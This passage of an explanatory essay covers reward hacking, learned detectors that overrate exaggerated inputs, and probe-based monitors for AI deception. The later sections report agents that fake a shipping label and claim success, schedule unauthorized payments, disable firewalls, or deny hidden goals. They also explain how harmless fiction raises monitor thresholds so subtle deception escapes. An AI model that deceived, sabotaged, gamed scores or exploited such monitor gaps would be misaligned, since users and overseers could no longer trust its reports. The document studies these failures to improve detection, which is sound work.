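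Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could achieve. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in that score, and *M* itself for only 57.1 percent. Log *M* did almost as well as √log *M*, at 99.0 percent, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. √log *M* fit better for the larger proxies. Returns diminish quickly under this law, since √log *M* grows by only 40 percent as the number of comparisons grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000.

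In this theory, the gain levels off instead of turning into a loss. Each answer's quality is independent of the others', so answers share no feature, such as length, that a reward model could extrapolate beyond the training range. The theory explains why a limited number of comparisons can't support unlimited improvement, but an account of caricatures also needs shared features.

### A caricature of a lawyer

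Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, produced a caricature on purpose. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to get a high score for legal answers. They wrote the scoring rule by hand instead of learning it from human choices, and it ignored whether the answer was correct. For each standard deviation above the original model's average, an answer earned 1 point for number of citations, 0.7 for legal jargon, and 0.3 for length. Each feature stopped counting at three standard deviations.

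They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal jargon terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |

Length changed the most relative to its normal variation, although it had the smallest weight in the rule. The trained model's answers also contain case names that look invented or mangled. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times in one set of answers, and "Bowers v. Hardy" resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The program that extracted the names shortened some of them, so the model didn't invent every odd name.

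Accuracy fell mostly because the model stopped giving a final "yes" or "no". When it did give one, it was right 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent before. But it gave only about 35 such answers, too few to show that its legal reasoning was intact or had improved. On a smaller set of questions, the model gave a final answer to only five and got one right.

Sahoo and Shenk suggest two explanations for the missing "yes" or "no". The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, since the rule didn't penalize leaving the answer out. Or the 256-token limit may have cut off the answer, which the instructions placed at the end of the response. The rule rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than would fit within the limit, and responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training.

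The cut-off seems the more likely explanation for most of the missing answers. The rule gives equally long and jargon-filled texts the same score whether or not they include a final answer, so it doesn't directly reward leaving the answer out. The token limit, however, cuts off the last line of long texts. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help settle the question, but Sahoo and Shenk haven't done so. They also trained only one model with one random seed.

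In both readings, the model exaggerated the features that earned points and neglected one that did not. Lawyers would reject missing answers, so a reward model trained on their choices would probably penalize them. The study therefore shows what optimizing for surface features can do, but not that learned reward models have the same preferences. It also did not find the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues found. Accuracy on the smaller set fell from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, as one might expect when the score never tracked correctness.

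### The pull towards typical text

Human preferences can also discourage exaggeration. The 2025 paper "Verbalized Sampling" argues that raters tend to favour familiar-sounding text. If so, a reward model trained on their choices should give extra reward to answers typical of ordinary writing.

Christian and colleagues found a similar tendency in single words. Words that are more common in English scored significantly higher as "the greatest thing ever" in eight of the ten reward models, and as "the best thing ever" in all ten. This is partly because positive words are more common. After adjusting for how positive each word was, the researchers still found a significant effect in five reward models for "greatest" and two for "best". For "the worst thing ever", the effect was significant in eight. They suspect that the effect comes from the language models on which the reward models were built,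 which had learned to predict common words. If so, raters' tastes may not be the cause.

A reward model can prefer both typical text and exaggeration, because an answer can be typical in one way and extreme in another. For example, "LOVE" is a common word in an emphatic form, and an assistant's reply can use familiar phrases and predictable ideas while being far longer, friendlier and more heavily formatted than most people would like.

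Suppose a reward model prefers both emphatic and typical text. An answer that is *x* standard deviations more emphatic than average gains *x* points for emphasis and loses *a* · *x*²/2 points for being unfamiliar. The score is highest at *x* = 1/*a*, which is two standard deviations above average when *a* = 0.5 and only 0.2 when *a* = 5. The preference for typical text limits the exaggeration, but for any positive *a* the highest-scoring answer is still more emphatic than average.

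This compromise works only if the reward model keeps lowering scores as text becomes stranger, and the optimized strings suggest that it may not. Hardly anyone would write "Keep it imperfections beautiful", yet the string containing it scored 9.68. Raters usually compare fluent answers written by a language model, so they rarely get to reject a string like that. Their preference for typical text could therefore affect how the reward model ranks ordinary answers but have little effect on how it scores very unusual ones.

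## Does training an AI on a learned score make it pursue caricatures?

A reward model that overrates exaggerated answers does limited harm if people use it only to rank ordinary ones. The greater worry is a capable system that seeks high scores. The argument is that a learned detector gives its highest scores to inputs far from any real instance of the concept, so such a system will find those inputs and produce them instead of what its designers wanted.

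An early version of the argument was a response to Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces, which are caricatures of happy people. Hibbard replied in 2006 that by the time such machines could be built, recognizers would be better than humans at recognizing happiness and wouldn't make that mistake.

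Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* gives the general argument that a function for judging whether an action looks good may be right about nearly every natural input and still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones.

The optimized pictures and texts described earlier support the claim about where the highest scores lie, although people could recognize some of them. There is also evidence that capable systems find flaws in a score. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls reward hacking in coding tasks a well-documented problem in the most advanced models. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. This evidence is indirect, because coding scores often come from automatic tests rather than learned detectors.

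### Turner's actor and grader

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner applied the argument to a design in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the designers succeed in making the actor seek only the plan with the highest grade, it will seek out any plan that makes the grader wildly overestimate the number of diamonds. A better actor makes the problem worse because it can search more plans for such errors.

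Turner compares a child who cares about working hard and behaving well with one who cares only about doing what his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve him. The second child starts spending time near the gym teacher, and if he became vastly more intelligent, he would look for whatever strange behaviour produced the highest rating. The first child has no reason to do either.

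Turner was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and 90 percent confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner calls robust grading both unnecessary and extremely hard.

Turner's argument is about systems whose main aim is the grade itself. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grade to choose, but his aim is to have fun. A system trained with a grader need not end up aiming for high grades, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to it either.

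The alternative is to give the system a value of its own. Turner suggests rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, so that it develops many small habits of thought that lead to diamonds. None of these habits has to be perfect, just as a person would still love sweets after losing one of the habits that lead to eating them. In Turner's sketch, such a system might start with an empty plan, generate five possible changes, and adopt one that it predicts will yield more diamonds. It would avoid lines of thought likely to fool its own judgement, because being fooled leads to fewer diamonds.

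### Does the distinction survive?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that searching for the highest grade is risky but doubted that the alternative avoids the problem, because training could instil a slightly wrong value. If designers reward a system for a photograph of diamonds that they mistake for real ones, it may come to value photographs of diamonds. Shah also imagined a third child, who values challenging work instead of hard work, and so takes increasingly difficult courses and gets worse grades. This child pursues a caricature of being a good student even though there is no grader to fool.

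Shah also argued that an imperfect grader is enough if the particular actor it grades can't exploit it. The grader could inspect the actor's reasoning as well as the finished plan. A system that considers only two or three plans can still be unsafe, depending on how it came up with them.

A defender of Turner's view answered that the actor-and-grader design works only if the actor cares about the grade and the grade is impossible to exploit, whereas a system with its own values needs only the right values. Shah replied that both designs depend on judging a system's plans accurately, because designers who misjudge plans during training will reward the wrong values. The defender still found the system with its own values more promising but agreed that this wasn't obvious. Shah would lean towards the actor-and-grader design for tasks where people don't yet know what they want.

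Another critic pointed out that a system that itself values diamonds still relies on its own concept of a diamond. If that concept differs from the programmer's, the system may make diamonds in a way that is clever by its own concept but looks to the programmer like exploiting a loophole.

The remaining disagreement is whether ordinary planning searches for errors in the system's concepts. Suppose a system's concept of diamonds wrongly includes a cheap imitation. Some participants expected its planning to find the imitation, because planning searches for whatever the system values most. Others answered that training had reinforced thoughts about making diamonds and had given the system no reason to think about imitations. Nobody in these discussions had an experiment to settle it.

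The distinction still holds for how hard a system searches for mistakes in a score. A system that wants high grades looks for mistakes, while one that wants diamonds may find one by accident. But both use concepts learned from examples. If a system's concept of a diamond responds more strongly to bigger and shinier stones, the system could make absurdly big and shiny ones without trying to fool anyone.

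Training can also produce a caricature in a system with no significant aims. Sahoo and Shenk trained a language model on a hand-written score, and it began to write jargon-filled legal answers because training made high-scoring text more likely, whether or not the model wanted a high score.

### The argument from faces

Yudkowsky had also argued that human values are fragile. If a designer leaves out just one component, such as boredom, a powerful system might repeat a single excellent moment forever. Katja Grace (2022) answers in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet networks that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. Almost none of the faces on a website of computer-generated portraits are blatantly wrong, although Grace once saw one made of neon green goo. People can forget a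 component when they write a list from memory, but a network that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, and small errors in values may be tolerable.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the test should be whether the most face-like image possible looks human. A face generator samples from the range of likely faces rather than searching for the picture that scores highest on a face detector. A system that pursues a goal, however, searches for the best outcome it can find.

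Some commenters thought Soares had asked the wrong question. One set all the random inputs of a face generator to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal face. Others replied that someone who wants an excellent essay needs to know which essay is best, and knowing which is most probable doesn't help. Turner objected that people don't pursue their own concepts this way either, since hardly anyone looks for the friend who would most strongly activate their mental detector for friends.

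The portraits are more relevant to training on a score than this exchange suggests, because the network that makes them was trained on a learned score. The website uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network. Its generator learns to make pictures that get high scores from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real photographs from generated ones. The generator still produces ordinary faces, probably because the discriminator keeps training too. If the generator starts to make faces with enormous eyes, those pictures become negative examples and their scores fall. One commenter predicted that faces would become strange if the discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued, but did not test this.

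Soares's test also depends on how good detectors can become. In 2018 Yudkowsky expected networks trained in the usual way to keep errors that a powerful intelligence could find. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought that adversarial training on misleading pictures could probably teach a large enough network, given enough data, to resist such errors.

Davis sees some support for Christiano in an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained classifiers adversarially, then altered photographs until the classifiers changed their answers. The changes were at most 30 units on a scale where two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds changed their answers too, but random changes of the same size had no effect. The classifiers had apparently learned to respond to features that people use.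 But the altered pictures stayed fairly close to real photographs, so they don't show what the most face-like image would look like.

### Guidance: between sampling and maximizing

Many image generators have a setting that moves them from sampling towards maximizing. These generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, the network computes how to change the picture to make it more like the training images.

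Classifier guidance adds a second direction, the one that most increases a classifier's confidence in the requested class. This combines ordinary sampling with the activation maximization described earlier, and a number called the guidance strength sets the balance between them. The classifier needs special training to recognize classes in noisy pictures.

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans removed the need for a classifier in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training, they randomly hide the label of some pictures, so one network learns to remove noise both with and without a label. To generate a dog, the network computes both directions and combines them:

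direction = general + *γ* × (dog − general),

where "general" is the direction without a label and *γ* is the guidance strength. According to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026), a strength of 1 gives ordinary samples of the class. Higher values give pictures that fit the label better but are less varied and often have oversaturated colours.

The formula has the same form as the one Hill and colleagues used to caricature faces, except that it uses pictures in general where theirs used the average face. But it exaggerates the direction of each step, not the finished picture, so the result need not be a caricature.

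In theory, guidance aims at pictures with probability proportional to

*p*(*x* | dog) · [*p*(*x* | dog) / *p*(*x*)]^(*γ* − 1),

where *p*(*x* | dog) is how common picture *x* is among dogs and *p*(*x*) is how common it is among all pictures. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes this as reweighting the class by a likelihood ratio. The logarithm of that ratio is a detector's score, with all pictures as the contrast set.

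To see the expected effect, suppose that muzzle length averages 2 among dogs with a standard deviation of 1, as before, and averages 0 across pictures in general. The table compares standard deviations of 1 and 2 for pictures in general.

| Guidance strength | Average dog, general spread 1 | Average dog, general spread 2 | Standard deviation of dogs, general spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
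| 2 | 4 | 2.29 | 0.76 |
| 7.5 | 15 | 2.55 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 50 | 2.63 | 0.23 |

If muzzle length varies equally in both groups of pictures, stronger guidance lengthens the muzzle without limit. If it varies more among pictures in general, the average gradually approaches 2.67, the length that a detector with this contrast set scores highest. The dogs then become nearly identical but only mildly exaggerated.

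Real generators don't follow this formula exactly. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) cites Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), who showed that two common sampling methods produce different distributions under the same guidance, and that neither distribution matches the formula. It also describes an analysis of a simplified Gaussian model, in which guidance shifts pictures towards the class average and amplifies features specific to the class. So guidance can make a picture more typical in some ways and more exaggerated in others.

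### What stronger guidance does

In *What does guidance do?* (2024), Chidambaram and colleagues studied two classes along a single line. Stronger guidance moved samples towards the edge of their class. With even a small error in the network's estimates, very strong guidance pushed samples outside the range of the real data. A mild exaggeration can therefore turn into something that no longer belongs to the class.

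*Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) extends the analysis to many classes and dimensions and finds that samples move to the edge only for "surface classes". With two classes on a line, both are surface classes, so the simpler setting couldn't show that other classes behave differently. This fits the pigeon experiments, in which the strongest response shifted when the contrast was on one side but not when it favoured no direction.

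Other analyses suggest that guidance mainly removes ambiguous cases. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) used two narrow groups of numbers centred on −1 and 1, and found that strong guidance pushed samples away from the boundary at 0. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) analysed a small grid where classes overlap. At a guidance strength of 15, the generator almost never produced points that the target class shares with other classes. It mostly kept the original proportions among the remaining points, so it did not collapse onto one extreme case.

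Moderate guidance often pushes generated photographs towards an ideal version of their subject. Tero Karras and colleagues report in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) that stronger guidance made pictures clearer but steered each class towards a few standard compositions. For example, an unusual palace gradually became a somewhat idealized one. Their method instead guides the network using a worse version of itself, which contrasts good pictures of a palace with bad ones rather than palaces with everything else. This produced more varied results.

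*Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023) reconstructs a person's face from the activations of a recognition network. As the guidance strength rose from 1 to 5, the reconstructed faces converged on one identity and resembled the original more closely. Expressions and backgrounds became less varied, while contrast and colour saturation increased. The recognition network measured the resemblance, and such networks barely distinguish a mild caricature from the true face, so slight exaggeration could have gone unnoticed.

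The clearest exaggeration comes from *Controlling Human Shape and Pose in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Domain Adaptation* (2024), which has separate guidance strengths for the text prompt and for a person's body shape. Both are usually set to 7.5. Raising the strength for body shape exaggerated the shape, and bodies had visible defects at a strength of 25. The pictures also began to look like the computer-generated figures used to train the model on body shape. Guidance exaggerated something that merely accompanied the concept, like the grass in pictures optimized for a horse probe.

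Guidance can even exaggerate typicality. *Don't Play Favorites* (2023) sorts training pictures by how unusual they are and guides a generator towards a chosen level. Stronger guidance towards the most unusual level produced more of the distinctive features, while stronger guidance towards the least unusual level of celebrity portraits produced more faces seen from the front.

None of these studies asked people to rate how typical or exaggerated the pictures were. Still, they support Soares's distinction between sampling and maximizing. They also suggest that moving from sampling toward maximizing first gives clearer and more standard examples, then can give exaggerated ones, and at the extreme can give defective ones.

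### What limits on search buy

A detector's highest-scoring inputs are the same whatever system searches for them, but whether a system reaches them depends on how hard it searches and what it searches for. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, argues that a system is more likely to exploit another model when it uses that model's output as its training signal, and when it has more computing power for finding an exploit. A weaker search may stop at a clear or mildly exaggerated instance.

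Suppose that one in a million of a language model's ordinary answers fools a reward model completely and outscores every honest answer. The chance of ending up with such an answer depends on the method of choosing:

| Method | Chance of an answer that fools the reward model |
|---|---|
| Take one ordinary answer | 0.0001% |
| Take the best of 7 | 0.0007% |
| Pick at random from the top 1 percent | 0.01% |
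| Take the best of 1 million | 63% |
| Search all possible answers | 100% |

Picking at random from the top few percent is called quantilization. If the cut-off is the top 1 percent, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely, so rare exploits stay rare. Turner objects that someone still has to choose the set of plans to pick from, and the set of all possible plans might contain few good ones even near the top.

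Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the original model gives a weaker guarantee. The usual penalty is based on the KL divergence from the original model, which is about 1.09 for the best of seven answers. With the same divergence, a model trained by reinforcement learning could give fooling answers a probability of about 10 percent, roughly 100,000 times their original share. The KL divergence is an average over all answers, so one rare kind can become far more common if the rest hardly change. This is a worst case, and training may never come across an answer that starts out so rare.

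Staying close to ordinary examples is also a disadvantage when the best answer is unusual. A participant in the debate over faces argued that this limit works for portraits because a good portrait is also a typical picture. They predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce nightmarish faces if a classifier guided it towards them.

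## What does this mean for monitors that read a model's activations?

A monitor only raises a flag when a score is high enough, whereas guidance and reinforcement learning use the score to change what a system produces. Ordinary traffic that happens to score high therefore matters more for a monitor than the strangest input that could produce a falsely high score. If harmless but dramatic text scores high, engineers have to raise the threshold to keep false alarms rare, and the monitor then misses subtler deception.

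### From a probe to a monitor

A probe scores the activations at one point in a text, so monitoring a conversation means running it repeatedly. Abdelwahab and colleagues ran a probe after every word of three-paragraph stories in which only the two sentences linking the paragraphs expressed a concept such as ambition. They counted the concept as present when the probe's sigmoid output was above 0.5. In the example they plot, the output rises above 0.5 when the words imply ambition and falls once the story moves on.

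A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense when about half of the examples contain the concept, but in real use almost all traffic is harmless. Suppose a company checks a million transcripts a day and 100 of them are deceptive. If the monitor flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, someone has to review about 10,000 false alarms to find at most 100 real cases.

Engineers can instead start from how many false alarms they can tolerate. They score a large sample of harmless transcripts and set the threshold at a score that only, say, 1 percent exceed. The monitor's detection rate is the share of deceptive transcripts that score above that threshold.

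### How harmless fiction can hide subtle deception

An assistant might deceive subtly by leaving a failed test out of its report, or blatantly by inventing an elaborate cover story. Suppose a deception probe's scores average 0 for honest transcripts, 2 for subtle deception and 5 for blatant deception, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the threshold is set at 2.33 to limit false alarms to 1 percent of honest transcripts, the monitor catches 37 percent of the subtle cases and nearly all of the blatant ones.

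Now suppose that some of the harmless traffic is fiction, such as a user's crime novel full of con artists, and that it scores 4 on average. Flagged fiction counts as a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise:

| Fiction as a share of harmless traffic | Threshold | Subtle deception caught | Blatant deception caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 37% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 2.55 | 29% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 2.97 | 17% | 98% |
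| 2% | 4.00 | 2.3% | 84% |

In the last row, the amount of fiction is twice the false-alarm limit, so the monitor can flag at most half of it, even if it flags no other harmless text. The threshold therefore has to rise to the middle of the fiction's range of scores, and hardly any subtle deception scores that high.

The most common measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For subtle deception, making 2 percent of the harmless traffic fiction lowers the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.90.

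A test set of mostly blatant cases would also hide the problem. If 90 percent of the deceptive test cases were blatant, the monitor would still catch 76 percent overall.

Role-play seems to raise the scores of real deception probes. von Klinski and colleagues had language models answer factual questions in character as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and 13 other people with false beliefs. On Llama 3.3 70B, six of the eight earlier probes separated the in-character falsehoods from the model's ordinary truthful answers with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. The instructions to play a character could explain much of this separation, because they accompanied only the false answers.

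The researchers counted these falsehoods as lies because they could mislead a user. A company whose customers write fiction would count flags on them as false alarms.

### What monitors catch in tests

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) shows how far AUROC and detection rate can differ. The study gave AI agents everyday chores in simulated apps, along with pressures such as a corrupted file or an order that conflicted with the user's request. One agent could not forward a shipping label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

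An AI judge compared the agents' reports with records of what they had done. To test probes, the researchers ran finished transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used the highest token score in each transcript. On transcripts from Google's Gemini models, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. A combined monitor had separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording, and flagged a transcript if any of the three crossed its threshold. Its AUROC was 0.943.

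| False alarms allowed per harmless turn | False claims caught, out of 37 | Deception caught by the combined monitor, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) | 7 (17.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) | 14 (35.9%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) | 29 (74.4%) |

There are so few deceptive transcripts that a handful of cases can change these percentages a lot. The combined monitor probably did worse at 2 percent because its three probes had to share one allowance of false alarms. GLM also read the transcripts rather than writing them, so its activations show how a reader represents another model's deception. And we can't tell from these figures whether harmless look-alikes pushed the thresholds up.

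*Telling FIBS*, also from October 2026, reports much stronger results. Its probes were trained on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. The researchers then tested the probes on agents with secret instructions to do something harmful alongside the user's task. In one example, a user asks an agent to repay friends for a holiday, and the agent also schedules an unauthorized payment labelled as resort fees.

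After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They ran the probe once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", and used the difference between the two scores. This cancels the effect of anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally.

On SHADE-Arena, a set of such sabotage tasks, the best AUROC was 0.987. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe flagged 73.0 percent of the steps from the first act of sabotage onward at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, 83.3 percent at 2 percent and 93.6 percent at 5 percent. The same kind of probe also did well on BashArena, which consists of system-administration and programming tasks. The table compares this kind of probe with Claude Haiku 5.5, which read the agents' visible words and actions as text.

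| Agent | Probe's AUROC | Text monitor's AUROC | Steps caught by probe at 1% false alarms | Steps caught by text monitor at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.980 | 0.976 | 73% | 35% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 0.967 | 66% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 0.967 | 92% | 48% |

In the first row, the two AUROCs are nearly identical, but the probe catches twice as many steps. As a text monitor of its own transcripts, Kimi K3 caught 76 percent of the steps, which was better than Haiku but worse than the probe.

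These results are hard to dismiss as detection of caricatures, because the harmless steps included realistic look-alikes. One of the secret tasks was to disable a firewall. Honest agents viewed or edited the firewall's list of permitted addresses in most runs, and a few switched the firewall off while debugging.

The sabotage was not always obvious in the text either. The researchers searched the agents' visible words and commands for phrases such as "side task" and "penetration test". Depending on the secret task, Qwen used such a phrase in 125 to 423 of 628 runs, but Kimi K3 in only 8 to 24. Yet the probe for Kimi K3 caught more of its steps than the probe for Qwen did. The comparison is loose because the models have different activations and each needed its own probe.

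The agents were still following instructions to sabotage, though, and the text monitors did not have access to those instructions. An agent's activations can reflect everything in its context, so the probes may have had an advantage. The best type of probe also depended on the model. On SHADE-Arena, at a 1 percent false alarm rate, a probe that combined many layers and tokens caught 64.5 percent of Kimi K3's steps, compared with 16.4 percent for a set of simple linear probes. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probes caught more, 45.6 percent compared with 29.1 percent.

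### Lies that look the same as the truth

*Telling FIBS* also tests lies that no one could identify from the text alone. The researchers trained a model to recommend a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers who asked about renting computer chips, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally for customers on a free plan, so the same denial was true when it was given to them.

At a threshold that allowed 2 percent false alarms, the probe caught 94 percent of the lies to business customers and flagged only 2 percent of the denials to free customers. The denials were so similar that the probe could not have relied on dramatic wording.

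Results were weaker for seven other models trained to hide a goal or habit. Across all eight, the median AUROC was 0.91 and the median detection rate was 40 percent at a false alarm rate of 2 percent. Two of the models had nearly the same AUROC (0.90 and 0.91), but the probe caught 17 percent of the lies from one and 42 percent from the other.

A simple alternative was to ask each model whether it had responded truthfully and compare the probabilities of its possible answers. This did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and a median detection rate of 39 percent.

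The probes caught only 5 percent of the lies from a model trained to do badly at maths problems in English. The researchers found signs that this model may not have represented the habit as its own when it denied having it. A probe that reads what a model believes can't catch a false statement that the model doesn't represent as false.

### What a 1 percent false-alarm rate covers

Both studies set false-alarm rates per turn or step, but the share of harmless tasks flagged at least once can be much higher. Agents in *AgentDecept* averaged 16 turns per task. If false alarms occurred independently, a rate of 1 percent per turn would flag about 15 percent of harmless tasks. Qwen's honest runs on BashArena averaged 78 steps, so the same rate per step would flag about 54 percent of them.

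False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the real shares should be lower. Detection also gets easier over a whole run because one flagged step may be enough to expose the sabotage. The fairest comparison would therefore report both false alarms and detection per run.

### Are the training examples caricatures?

Language models rarely deceive people spontaneously in tests, so researchers often tell them to lie, put them in a role that calls for lying, or have another model write the lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that many of these examples may not be strategic deception, in which a model deliberately tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

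In one example, a prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK casts Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. The model describes its own stiff posture and "mask of professional calm" before assuring the President that everything is secure. It seems to treat the task as writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it often answered "an AI safety researcher", but it seldom gave that answer for prompts from real applications.

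A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they struggled to get it to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen might be sincere. If researchers label such claims as lies, a probe could learn the wrong concept, and a test with the same labels would not reveal the mistake.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous lies in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to. Probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed lies reached an AUROC of at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous lies.

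The gap was wider when probes classified answers as inventions, omissions or honest. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified 99.5 percent of honest answers but only 16 percent of spontaneous inventions and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions.

Luikham suggests that instructed deception appears more strongly in the model's activations. If so, it would matter where a monitor's threshold is set. With the invented numbers from earlier, a threshold of 2.5, halfway between the averages for honest and blatant transcripts, catches 31 percent of subtle deception. A threshold of 1, halfway between honest and subtle, catches 84 percent of subtle deception and nearly all blatant deception, but it also flags 16 percent of honest transcripts.

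The position of the threshold can't be the whole explanation, because AUROC does not depend on it. The two kinds of lies must also differ in direction, and the average directions for instructed and spontaneous deception did overlap only partly, with cosine similarities of 0.44 to 0.52. Luikham offers another possible reason for the asymmetry. An AI judge labelled the spontaneous examples, and its mistakes may have kept the probe from relying on quirks of the prompts. The study covers only one model.

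There is evidence that probes trained on artificial lies can work on more realistic ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes trained on contrasting honest and dishonest instructions and tested on strategic deception. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 90 percent accuracy at distinguishing deceptive from honest arguments written by language models.

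The training data for *Telling FIBS* were also largely artificial, and the monitored models had written almost none of them. But artificial examples need not be exaggerated. About three quarters of the transcripts came from existing datasets, with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added at the end. Answering "Yes" after a false statement is an undramatic lie. This may help explain why the probes worked on agents that rarely said what they were doing.

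Test data can also be exaggerated. One test in the same study covered questions on which Chinese models often repeat their government's position. An AI judge rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, and the researchers kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100. The probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, but this filter had removed the ambiguous answers that would have been hardest to classify.

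Models under pressure to avoid detection may also deceive less obviously, so a monitor tested on blatant cases could do worse than expected.

### Remedies

The best-supported remedy is to add training examples in which deception occurs without the features that usually accompany it, or those features occur without deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that a probe can't distinguish the true answer from the answer the task calls for if the two are the same in all its training examples.

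For this purpose, von Klinski and colleagues used training questions that demanded a wrong answer. They also tested their new probe on role-play by placing both a true and a false answer after the same instructions to play a character. Two probes that had done well on ordinary role-play fell below chance on this test, one from 0.90 to 0.33. The new probe reached 0.976, and the most similar earlier probe reached 0.885.

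The same approach should work for harmless fiction, but engineers would have to label it as harmless. In the invented example with fiction at 2 percent of harmless traffic, if retraining lowered only fiction's average score, from 4 to 2, the threshold would fall from 4.0 to 2.6. The monitor would then catch 27 percent of subtle deception instead of 2.3 percent. In practice, retraining might also lower the scores of subtle deception, which shares some features with fiction.

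New examples can only remove the confusions that researchers think of. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions, but its AUROC was only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same role-play instructions.

How closely a probe's training data matches actual traffic also matters. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes to decide which of a model's answers needed expert review during training. The method worked better with larger models, but false alarms could rise to impractical levels when the probe was trained on a different kind of data than the data it was used on. A company should therefore include its own harmless traffic, including fiction, when it trains a probe and sets the threshold.

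There is less direct evidence for using examples graded by subtlety. Luikham's results suggest that subtler lies make better training data, but none of these studies compares training sets that differ only in how blatant the lies are. In *Telling FIBS*, more training data helped, and performance was still improving with the full training set. With the size fixed at 15,000 or more transcripts, adding more kinds of data changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015.

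Monitors could also use separate probes for different kinds of deception. Boxo and colleagues found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried information about deception, depending on the model, so a single linear probe may miss some of it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compares 2,000 probes. The best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. But every extra probe can add false alarms, as the combined monitor in *AgentDecept* shows.

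Reporting detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates reveals differences that AUROC hides, as in the BashArena results, though it doesn't improve the monitor itself. Reporting subtle and blatant cases separately would also show whether a good average depends on the blatant ones.

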